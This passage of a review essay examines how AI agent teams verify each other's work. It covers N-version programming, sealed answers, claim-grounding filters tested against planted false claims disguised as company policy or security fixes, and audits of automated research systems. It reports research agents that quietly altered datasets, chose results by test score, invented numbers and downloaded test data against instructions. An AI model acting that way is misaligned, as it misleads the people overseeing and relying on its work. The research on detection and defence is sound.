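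To find the duplicates, an agent has to go back to the raw data and count the distinct records itself. It will still miss them if it compares row numbers too, since each copy has its own. New data might contradict some of the chance findings, but if the same system exports the new data, every record may again appear twice. A check's value therefore depends on how far back it starts as well as on how independent its method is.

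Nearly all the evidence on this remedy is about whether separate results or programs were correct. Only one experiment, on sealed answers, tests whether an agent adopts another agent's false claim.

### Sixteen agents and an incomplete crystal

Jihan Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, gave the same research task to sixteen separate sessions of one model, which the transcripts record as Claude Opus 5. Each agent had to search a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms, for the best material for storing methane. The measure was deliverable capacity, the volume of gas a material releases when the pressure falls from 65 to 5.8 bar. Earlier research puts the best credible values at about 190 to 200 cubic centimetres of gas per cubic centimetre of material.

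The agents worked alone, didn't know about each other, and had up to a week. Each had about 7% of the computing time needed to simulate every structure. Eight randomly chosen agents had to pass seven checks, including a plausibility test for each structure, random audits, and a fresh run of the headline calculation. The other eight received the same scientific norms without enforcement. Before the launch, Kim audited the database for missing electric charges and excluded six entries whose defects would distort the results, but the agents didn't know which ones.

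| Outcome | Checked agents (of 8) | Unchecked agents (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reran the final calculation from saved files | 8 | 1 |
| Named an excluded entry as the best material | 7 | 8 |
| Recognised that entry as incomplete | 0 | 0 |

The enforced checks clearly changed how the agents worked, but not whether their conclusions were valid. All fifteen agents that chose an excluded entry chose the same one. They reported capacities between 206.7 and 207.2, a range smaller than the simulation's uncertainty.

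The entry describes a real copper compound with part of it missing. In the published crystal, positively charged sheets alternate with negatively charged clusters of boron and chlorine. Whoever prepared the database entry removed these clusters along with the solvent, and the simulation treated the space they left as room for methane. This raised the simulated capacity to about 7 units above that of the best valid material.

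Redoing the calculation couldn't reveal the error because the calculation was correct for the structure in the file. A fresh run with new random numbers only tests whether the answer depends on chance. Another simulation program would probably have given much the same answer from the same file. The prescribed method also ignored electric charge, so the missing charges didn't disturb the simulation. An agent could find the error only by comparing the entry with the published crystal structure or by checking that the entry's charges balanced.

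At least ten agents recorded warning signs, such as bare copper atoms or unusually large empty spaces, but took them as reasons for the material's excellent performance. One agent correctly calculated a charge of +8 on the four copper atoms, then balanced it with negative groups that weren't in the file. The agents' instructions included a rule about balanced charges, but no agent applied it successfully to this entry.

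The experiment had almost no power to detect a benefit from the checks. Only one agent named a valid material. It was in the checked group, but it succeeded because it had never examined the faulty entry. Since all eight unchecked agents failed, at least five of the eight checked agents would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The checks could have shown a benefit only by exposing the faulty entry, which they didn't target.

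There were also few calculation errors for recomputation to catch. When Kim simulated fifteen of the reported materials again, the results differed from the agents' values by only 0.2 units on average. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that recomputation helps a team whose agents miscopy or invent numbers. It covers one model and one task, and the checked agents reran their own calculations already knowing the first answer. The experiment didn't test a blind check of the same file.

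The agents' agreement was good evidence about their search of the valid materials but no evidence about whether the database was correct. They had screened between about 100 and 5,000 structures by different methods, yet eleven reported the same copper framework, with a capacity of about 199. Kim's separate calculation covered 2,344 valid structures, and at least one agent had reported each of the nine best. But in any group of three of the sixteen agents, a majority would have supported the faulty entry.

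### The failure of independence in N-version programming

Software engineers studied a more demanding form of repetition long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams working separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the output that the majority agree on. If the versions fail independently, adding more of them makes a wrong majority very unlikely.

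In the classic test of this assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

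The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently at their separate rates. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, a program could check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson didn't think unclear requirements had caused the shared faults, and the faults they had analysed occurred at both universities. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Its supporters objected, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply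 to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### Why separate work can share errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. The average of θ over all inputs, p, is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input. For two programs chosen separately,

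P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ across inputs. Independence would give p², so two programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. As soon as some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If every input is equally difficult, two programs fail together on 0.01% of inputs. If instead all the failures fall on 2% of inputs, and half of the programmers get each of those inputs wrong, two programs fail together on 0.5% of inputs, fifty times as often. A majority vote of three programs then fails on 1% of inputs, as often as a single program does.

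Keeping agents apart prevents them from copying each other's mistakes, but it doesn't make a difficult task easier. If most agents would overlook the row numbers when removing duplicates, several agents working separately will usually agree on the wrong count.

Littlewood and Miller extended this model to different development methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B and average failure rates p_A and p_B, the chance of a joint failure is

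P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance between the two methods' chances of failure across inputs is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the theoretical argument for having a different model, or the same model with a different method, repeat the work.

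### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to agents instead of students. They combined five coding tools with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

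This excess is smaller than the students' but comes largely from one kind of mistake. Two of the launch conditions require the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several coding tools, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

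Ron and colleagues also tested majority votes among every possible set of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote, and they present this as strong evidence for the practical value of N-version programming. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of all single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would be 173. Voting works well against failures confined to one program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and some sets of three still failed on 419 inputs.

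Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with twelve models, five programming languages and 224 medium-difficulty competition problems. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and counted each of the rest as correct only if it passed every remaining test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five.

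They then divided each gain by the gain that independent failures would have allowed. For votes of three, the results were:

| What varied | Share of possible gain, all three the same | Share of possible gain, at least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, but gave less than half the gain that independence would have allowed. Changing the prompt had little effect, even though one of the three prompts asked for an unconventional solution. Telling the same model to try another approach is therefore unlikely to add much independence. The strongest pair of models scored 0.97, below the 0.98 that its better member scored alone.

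Different wrong outputs can also have a common cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of judging a grid by totals such as its dimensions when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. A team that compares only outputs might mistake such programs for independent attempts. The study didn't include the largest models, so the exact shares may not apply to stronger ones.

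### A blind reimplementation

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, used blind reimplementation to check the statistics in a study of attacks on agents. The study's program combined suspicion scores for separate events and calculated how well the totals distinguished attacks from harmless activity. Corll first recalculated the published figures from the saved scores. This could reveal a reporting error, but Corll points out that a check written after reading the original code might copy a hidden bug.

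Two further implementations therefore used only a specification of the mathematics, without the original code, the earlier check or the expected values. Both reproduced, to six decimal places, the four main accuracy measures and a constant used in the calculation.

Agreement between implementations is evidence only about the parts of the program that affected the results. For one measure, 125 of the 360 comparisons between an attack and a harmless case were ties, so the implementations could match only if they counted ties the same way. But the events were already in order, so a missing sorting step would have gone unnoticed, and the number of harmless cases was odd, so no implementation had to calculate a median from two middle values. Corll built test cases for both steps, and the implementations agreed on these too.

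The same precaution applies to removing duplicates. If two agents write separate scripts and test them on a file without duplicates, both scripts will correctly delete nothing, even if one of them can't detect duplicates. Their agreement is evidence that the scripts work only if the test file contains duplicates with different row numbers.

Corll's check found no bug in the main results, so it demonstrates a procedure but doesn't show how often the procedure catches errors. The check also reused the suspicion scores without running the model that produced them. If the scores had been wrong, all the implementations would have agreed on a wrong result, much as the materials agents agreed on the incomplete crystal.

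### Answering before seeing the claim

Agents can also re-derive a factual claim without writing a program. In Chain-of-Verification (2023), an early method for a single model, the model drafts an answer and then writes questions to check its facts. It answers these questions without seeing the draft, then uses the answers to revise the draft. Hiding the draft keeps the model from repeating its wording, but the model still relies on the same knowledge. As the study of medical images showed, a fresh attempt by the same model often repeats its error. Panels apply the same idea to several models, each of which solves the problem once.

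A more recent experiment, in Guangjun Liu's *The Civilization Framework* (2026), applies re-derivation to claims from another agent. Liu tested Claude Opus 5 on questions with checkable answers and showed it a plausible but wrong answer attributed to another agent. In one condition, the model saw the wrong answer first. In another, it had to record its own answer before seeing the wrong one, which Liu calls sealing. Each condition produced 212 trials from 53 questions.

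When the model could only search the web, it adopted the wrong answer in 54.2% of trials if it saw the claim first and in 31.6% if it had already sealed its own answer. When it could also open web pages and run code, it adopted the wrong answer in only 4.2% of trials, even if it saw the claim first. The extra tools therefore helped more than sealing, which still left a substantial risk. The wrong answers were near misses, such as a publication date in place of the date of an event, so the model may have reached some of them on its own.

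Liu treats these results as exploratory because the model's use of tools did not meet a condition set before the experiment. The prompts for the two orders also differed in length, which may explain part of the gap between 54.2% and 31.6%. Still, the experiment measures adoption of a false claim directly, and its results support combining a sealed answer with a way to check it.

In the research team, the lead agent could give a checking agent the raw file and ask how many distinct records it contains, without sharing the data agent's report. The checking agent would record its count and the columns it compared before seeing the report. If the counts differ, the lead agent can inspect a few records that only one agent counted. If they agree, the list of columns shows whether both agents made the same mistake about the row numbers.

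## Does tying claims to tool outputs stop errors from spreading?

Grounding gives the team a rule for what to use when an agent's report contradicts a tool output. If the data agent reports that the duplicates are gone but a checking agent's count of distinct records contradicts this, the other agents use the count because it comes from a tool, no matter how many agents have repeated the report.

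One set of experiments follows a planted false claim through working teams with and without a rule that ties claims to tool outputs. The other evidence is about whether auditors find errors in finished research, or whether checking improves finished work.

### From a message to a list of claims

To ground a message, a program or an agent splits it into claims that someone could check separately, looks for evidence on each one, and labels it confirmed, contradicted or unverified. Only confirmed claims enter the record of what the team treats as known.

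Suppose the research team's raw file has 20,000 rows because each of 10,000 records appears twice. The data agent reports that its script ran without errors and removed the duplicates, so the file contains none. Grounding would treat this message as three claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The script ran without errors | Log of the run | Confirmed |
| The script removed duplicates | 20,000 rows before, 20,000 after | Contradicted |
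| The file contains no duplicates | None yet | Unverified |

The analysis depends on the third claim. The unchanged row count doesn't show whether it is true, because a file that never had duplicates would also keep all its rows. Someone has to count the distinct records to check it, but a tool that compares whole rows, as the faulty script did, would wrongly confirm the claim. A "confirmed" label therefore means only that a claim passed a particular test.

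### A filter between the agents

Xie and colleagues automated these steps in a program that intercepts every message between agents. It leaves the team's roles and connections as they are. A message goes through four stages:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the message into claims.
2. A still smaller language model compares each claim with those already confirmed. A claim that follows from them becomes green, one that contradicts them becomes red, and any other becomes yellow.
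3. Depending on the setting, the program looks up evidence on yellow claims, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether it supports them. A yellow claim can turn green or red, or stay yellow if the evidence doesn't settle it.
4. If any claim is red, the program holds the message back and returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the red claims and sends the rest.

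The light setting skips the third stage and forwards yellow claims tagged as uncertain. The balanced setting looks up yellow claims only when they come from coordinators, summarisers and other agents whose output reaches much of the team. The strict setting looks up all yellow claims.

The program also records where each claim came from and which other claims it supports or contradicts. If a claim later proves false, a developer can trace the work that relied on it. This also works on old logs from teams that ran without the filter.

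In the research team, the claim that the file contains no duplicates would start yellow, since no confirmed claim supports or contradicts it. The data agent isn't a coordinator, so the light and balanced settings would forward the claim with a tag. The strict setting would try to check it, but a store of general knowledge contains nothing about this file. The claim would stay yellow unless the developer had added a tool that can count the records.

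A wrongly confirmed claim could do more harm than an unlabeled one. If the program has wrongly marked "the file contains no duplicates" green, a later, correct report of duplicates contradicts a confirmed claim, so the program marks the report red and prompts its author to rewrite it.

Xie and colleagues therefore wanted the second-stage model to have a high threshold for confirming claims. The percentages they report fit a test of 52 claims, 44 of which lacked support. The small model wrongly confirmed one of the 44, while GPT-4o-mini wrongly confirmed nine. But the small model also confirmed only four of the eight supported claims and would have left the other four for a further check.

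### How often did the false claim get through?

The main test covered teams in three frameworks (MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph) and 60 tasks in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. In every run, Xie and colleagues planted one false claim in one message, either stated plainly or presented as company policy or an urgent security fix. They tested each defence in 1,080 runs.

They compared the filter with three other defences. In self-review, each agent checks its own message before sending it. AGrail screens whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. A route guard checks which agent may act next. In the table, a safe completion is a usable final output without the planted error.

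| Defence | Output free of the error (%) | Safe completions (%) | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32 | 32 | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, light | 89 | 88 | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced | 93 | 91 | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94 | 93 | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79 | 11 | 19,902 | 99 |
| Route guard | 76 | 16 | 13,323 | 65 |

The 32% for self-review is an average over very different results. Self-review kept 85% of outputs clean when the false claim was plain, but only 4% when it looked like company policy and 8% when it looked like a security fix. The light filter kept 97%, 80% and 92% clean in the same three cases. Plain false claims rarely succeeded even without a defence, so the filter mainly helped against the well-presented ones. An agent reviewing its own message has only its own judgement to test an official-sounding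 claim, while the filter compares the claim with something outside the message.

AGrail and the route guard usually kept the error out of the final output, but they rarely left the team with anything usable. The filter worked on single claims, which helped because it could remove a false one and let the rest of the message through.

The filter also reduced the spread of the false claim inside the team. In LangGraph, the share of agents holding it at the end fell from 80% without a defence to 18% with the light filter and 4% with the strict one. In AutoGen, it fell from 76% to 17% and 8%. When Xie and colleagues fitted their cascade model to these runs, the recovery rate was zero whenever the filter was on. The filter apparently protected the team by keeping the claim out, rather than by getting agents to drop it after adopting it, although recovery is hard to estimate when few agents hold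 the claim.

Looking up uncertain claims helped most where a coordinator passed them on. With the company-policy version in LangGraph, where all messages go through a hub, the light filter kept 58% of outputs clean, the balanced filter 86%, and the strict filter 85%. In AutoGen's group chat, which has no hub, the balanced filter gave about the same protection as the light one at the same cost. Some false claims got past all three filters. With the security-fix version in LangGraph, each filter kept 76.7% of outputs clean. The overall gap of about one percentage point between the balanced and strict filters could be due to chance.

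The token figures cover only the runs that ended well. If failed runs used as many tokens, the light filter used the fewest per safe completion, at about 24,000, compared with 34,000 for the balanced filter, 40,000 for self-review and 62,000 for the strict filter. But this calculation assumes that every run contains a planted error. A team that rarely produces false claims would use tokens to filter every message and benefit only occasionally.

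### Checking without the power to block

Xie and colleagues then removed one part of the strict filter at a time:

| Version | Output free of the error (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.2 | 7,365 |
| Filter that can't block or send back | 3.1 | 34,991 |
| Filter without screening or look-ups | 14.4 | 14,708 |
| Filter that doesn't split messages into claims | 40.0 | 11,663 |

The filter that couldn't block messages used almost five times as many tokens as an undefended team but gave hardly any more protection, because other agents could still read and use the false claims it detected. In the ordinary failures described earlier, too, no response to a flagged problem removed the fault. The research team's review agent therefore needs a way to stop the analysis or withdraw the file if it notices the duplicates.

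The undefended teams failed almost every time, so this test probably mainly used the well-presented false claims. Xie and colleagues caution that the 40% result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 49 points. Any yes-or-no outcome with a 40% success rate has that standard deviation, so the figure doesn't show that the filter was unstable.

Several features of the experiments favour the filter. Xie and colleagues both planted the false claims and built the knowledge base, so it probably covered the facts in dispute. The competing defences had no such reference. Each run contained a single planted claim, and the attacker never adapted to the filter. Agents' own mistakes are more varied, and many concern details of the current task that no knowledge base covers. However, the models that did the checking were small, and a stronger one might catch more false claims or confirm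 fewer by mistake. The results are good evidence that a team can contain a false claim when it has a reliable source to check against, but we can learn little from them about how often such a source exists.

### Audits with and without the working files

A reviewer of finished research, like an agent reading a teammate's report, can check whether the text is consistent but not whether it describes what happened. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much the working files help with this problem. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them.

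They gave both systems an invented classification task and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 30% flipped, an honest method can't score much above 70%. One run of Agent Laboratory reported 71%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. Another run generated its own data, with faster training or prototyping logged as the reason. Neither final paper mentioned these changes to the data, so readers could hardly have found out without the code and logs.

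Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit research for flaws such as data leakage and selective reporting. It was right in 51% of cases when it saw only the paper, barely better than chance, and in 74% when it also saw the logs and code. The logs mainly exposed questionable choices of benchmarks, metrics and results, and the code exposed faulty implementations.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later journal version of the study gives accuracies of 53.7% and 81.5%. Even with the files, the auditor was therefore wrong in almost one case in five. It also cites an adversarial test in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and some language-model reviewers accepted as many as 82% of these papers.

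Outside auditors often can't get the files they need. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems for automated research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Access is easier to fix inside a team of agents, because the developer decides what the agents log and who can read it.

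### Altered claims in a research record

How a team stores its records also affects what an auditor finds. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves every query, the resulting report and the state of the code at that point. The paper compares the system's records with those of Kosmos, another automated research system, and of a general coding agent. All three had worked on classifying variable stars.

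From each system's final report, they took 50 claims and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. Auditors running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models then looked for the altered claims. The score, F1, combines the share of flagged claims that were false (precision, P) with the share of false claims that the auditor flagged (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

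With DiscoveryAgent's full record, the strongest auditor scored 0.965, which corresponds to about one missed error and one false alarm per 50 claims. With only the report, it scored 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would score 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the 25 altered ones. Finding four of them with no false alarms would score about 0.28.

Auditors did less well with the other two systems' records, even when those records contained the evidence. In one case, a report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% when the true value was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found only pointed to the file containing that value. In another, the report left out a warning that the coding agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was spread across separate experiments.

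Queen and colleagues also asked eight people to find planted errors in a research paper within an hour. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full record and an audit agent that could search it. People with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors, while those without it found 0.25. The groups were tiny, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of the record from the benefit of an AI assistant. Of the 33 problems the audit group reported, 19 matched no planted error, although some may have been real faults.

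Every altered claim in these tests contradicted something in the record, so a careful enough search could find it. Queen and colleagues note that the scores measure how well auditors find errors in the records, not whether the science is correct. Such an audit would miss a false premise that the agents had recorded consistently from the start.

The system also caught one serious error that nobody had planted. In a project on protein mutations, an audit agent traced some suspicious predictions to test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded against instructions. The record showed when this had happened, so Queen and colleagues restored the project to its state at the end of the fifth round, blocked the download and repeated the work from there. A team with only a final report would probably have had to discard the whole project.

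### The same model with something to look up

A checker with access to evidence can be useful even if it runs on the same model as the agent it checks. In *VeriHarness*, one model first attempts a task ten times. Two copies of the model then inspect the results, using the source files and calculation tools. One looks for evidence to settle the claims on which the attempts differ. The other tries to refute the claims that all the attempts share. A third copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and lists the corrections it needs.

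In one illustration, the task is to find a company's revenue in its final annual report. Two of three attempts give $100 million from an earlier draft, and the third gives $120 million from the final version. A vote would choose the wrong amount. The first checker finds that the final report replaced the draft. The second finds that all three attempts reported the figures in dollars when they are in euros.

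Agreement between attempts was weak evidence of correctness on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

*VeriHarness* reports average scores over five sets of office, spreadsheet and coding tasks:

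| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge that only reads the attempts | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Checker with file access but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten attempts | 62.7 | 63.1 |

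A checker that had access to the files but no set procedure did about as well as the best judge that only read the attempts. Dividing the work between checkers and giving them written instructions on what to check, such as whether a growth rate covers the years in its label, produced the further gain. This matters for grounding in general, because an agent that must attach evidence to a claim can easily attach evidence that doesn't test it.

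The second checker never refuted a claim that all the attempts had right, but it missed shared errors. In about 70% of those misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step. When the researchers let the system write further instructions based on its own failures, it learned not to accept a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the existing answers.

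These scores measure the quality of finished work, and the attempts were separate, so no false claim could spread from one to another. The scores still support giving the research team's review agent the raw file and a list of specific checks, even if the team has only one model.

### What a tool output cannot settle

A claim can match its source exactly and still be false, like the capacity calculated for the incomplete crystal in the previous section. The same is true of claims based on measurements. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned how it had identified them. A record of each claim's source helps a team find everything that depends on a bad source, but only after someone discovers that the source is bad.

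A real quotation may also fail to support the claim attached to it. The prank-website note in the fact-checking study was quoted correctly, so a program that only looked for its words in the source would have accepted it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) lists proper citation, the interpretation of results and the detection of fabricated descriptions among the difficulties encountered in building an automated researcher. A program can easily check that a source exists, but deciding what the source implies takes judgement, usually from another language model.

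Agents can misreport what a tool returned. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation of an earlier version of The AI Scientist in which four of seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. A developer can reduce this risk by having a program copy the output directly into the team's record, so that no agent has to restate it. But accurately copied output can still be poor evidence. The system that Miyai and colleagues built runs each experiment automatically and marks the code as free of bugs if a results file appears, a test that the data agent's useless script would pass.

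Accurate numbers can still mislead if an agent chose them for their results. Luo and colleagues gave the two research systems five candidate experiments to choose from, then reversed the order of the test scores without changing the training and validation scores. Both systems favoured experiments with high test scores, even when the other scores were poor. If a system tries many methods and reports the one that did best on the test data, a tool output supports the number in its paper, but the number overstates how well the method works. An auditor can see this only from a log that includes the experiments left out of the paper.

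Finally, tools cannot settle every claim. Ding and colleagues rank the available checks from formal proof checkers, through software tests and physical experiments, down to human judgement and a model's own opinion. In the research team, a tool can count records and recalculate a standard error, but it cannot determine whether the comparison group was a sensible choice or whether the result matters. The team could never finish its report without using some unverified claims, but it can at least keep the "unverified" label attached when the writing agent turns them into prose.

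## What do these checks cost in tokens, time and throughput?

A check uses resources that the team could have spent on its work, and sometimes it stops work that was right. It can cost the team four things:

- tokens, the units of text that a developer pays a model to read and write
- waiting time before the next agent can start
- sound results that stand still because of a false alarm
- human attention for disputes that the agents can't settle.

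A check that uses few tokens can still take a lot of time or reduce throughput. For example, a reviewer that costs a few cents per result still takes up a lot of a person's time if they have to deal with twenty unfounded objections a day.

The experiments below measure token use, time or throughput, along with either the accuracy of final answers or the share of known bugs found. None tracks a false claim as it passes through a working team.

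### Delay in parallel and in series

The members of a panel don't need each other's output, so they can work at the same time, and the panel takes only as long as its slowest member. If three reviewers need 4, 5 and 9 minutes (invented numbers), all the verdicts are in after 9 minutes, although the developer pays for the tokens of all three. A discussion takes longer because each round has to wait for the one before it. If the same reviewers then read each other's verdicts and revise their own in two more rounds of 9 minutes each, the team waits 27 minutes in total. The steps of a review loop also have to run in sequence, because the worker can't revise until the reviewer has answered.

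Mieczkowski and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering, to describe this limit. If a share *p* of a job can be split among *s* agents and the rest has to happen in order, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Five agents can finish a job 3.6 times as fast as one agent if 90% of it can be split, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. A check that everyone has to wait for belongs to the part that can't be split, so it slows a fast team proportionally more than a single agent. If a job takes one agent 100 minutes and 80 of those can be split, five agents finish it in 36 minutes. A ten-minute review at the end adds 10% to the single agent's time and 28% to the team's.

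Real teams speed up less than the law predicts. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents coding jobs with twenty subtasks each. The median speedup was 1.36 when subtasks were assigned in advance. When the agents divided the work themselves, the median was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. The teams that divided their own work also sent more messages and overwrote each other's files. On jobs in which most subtasks depended on earlier ones, even teams with assigned subtasks used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent, for a speedup of 1.13.

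### A worked example

In this invented example, a team produces 100 results, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong results and objects to 10% of the right ones. It therefore raises 15 objections, of which 6 catch errors and 9 hold up sound results, and it lets 4 errors pass.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on what an error would have cost. Reviewing every result pays if

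p · c · L > (1 − p) · f · H + R

*p* is now the share of results that are wrong, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct results it objects to. *L* is the loss avoided by catching one error, *H* the cost of clearing up one false alarm, and *R* the cost of one review.

Let the unit be the cost of producing one result. Suppose a review costs a twentieth of that and a false alarm a tenth. Catching an error is worth 1 if nothing depends on the result, and 10 if the error would have spoiled ten later results. For 100 results, the averages are:

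| Wrong results | Later results each error spoils | Errors caught | Sound results held up | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 60 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 6 | 6.0 |

When errors become rarer, the gain falls by nine-tenths, but the overhead hardly changes because the reviewer still reads everything and still objects to a tenth of the sound results. Reviewing everything is clearly worthwhile only in the second row, where errors are common and other work builds on them.

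False alarms also delay dependent work, and the table doesn't include that delay. If ten later results wait for each result under review, the 9 false alarms hold up 90 further results. The team can let the later work continue provisionally, but it has to redo that work whenever the objection was justified.

The rate at which a person can settle objections can limit the whole team's throughput. Suppose a person has to settle every objection and can manage 20 a day. If 10 of every 100 results are wrong and the reviewer raises 15 objections per 100, the backlog grows once the team produces more than 133 results a day. Reducing the wrong results to 1 in 100 lowers the objections to 10.5 and raises the limit to 190. Halving the reviewer's false alarms, with 10 results still wrong, would raise the limit by the same amount. A developer who wants more throughput may therefore gain as much from a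 more precise reviewer as from much more accurate workers.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Agents that check each other do more reasoning in total, so a fair test gives a single agent the same budget. Tran and Kiela (2026) ran such a test in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require several linked facts. They capped the thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. A single agent received the whole allowance, while five team designs divided it among their members. One of the designs included a sceptic to point out pitfalls and other interpretations.

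The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across four models and two question sets. It leaves out one design, in which agents solved separate parts of the question in parallel.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Steps in sequence | Roles, including a sceptic | Debate | Several answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
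| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With a cap of 100 tokens, the models produced hardly any useful reasoning. At every higher cap, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. Most teams nearly matched the single agent at 10,000 tokens, which suggests that splitting a small token budget among agents was a large part of their problem.

Under the same cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 220 to 290 as a single agent and about twice as many in the sequential team, so the comparison somewhat favoured the teams. This may explain the main exception, in which debating agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three to five points higher than the ordinary single agent on one of the question sets.

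Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team's last agent receives. If the team produces M from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the information that one quantity carries about another. An agent with C could write the same messages itself and then decide as the team would, so its best possible error rate can't be higher. The argument assumes that the agent makes full use of C. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random words, the sequential team did better than the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic never reversed the order.

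The inequality doesn't apply when a checking agent opens the raw file or runs a program, because its message then contains information that was not in C. The same is true if the agent runs on a model that has information the first model lacks. The theorem is therefore an argument against agents that only reread and discuss the same material, not against grounding.

Other comparisons had similar results. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a workshop study in which debate scored 1.3 points higher than a vote over repeated answers with equal computing time, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. In that study, no arrangement of agents using an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. In Pavlíček and colleagues' own earlier work on fact-checking, a hearing with several roles used twelve to thirteen times as many model calls as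 a single judge and got three fewer claims right in each of two sets of a hundred. On fixed evidence, as described earlier, a vote of five did as well as a judge corrected by a hearing and used similar resources.

### When the task involves tools

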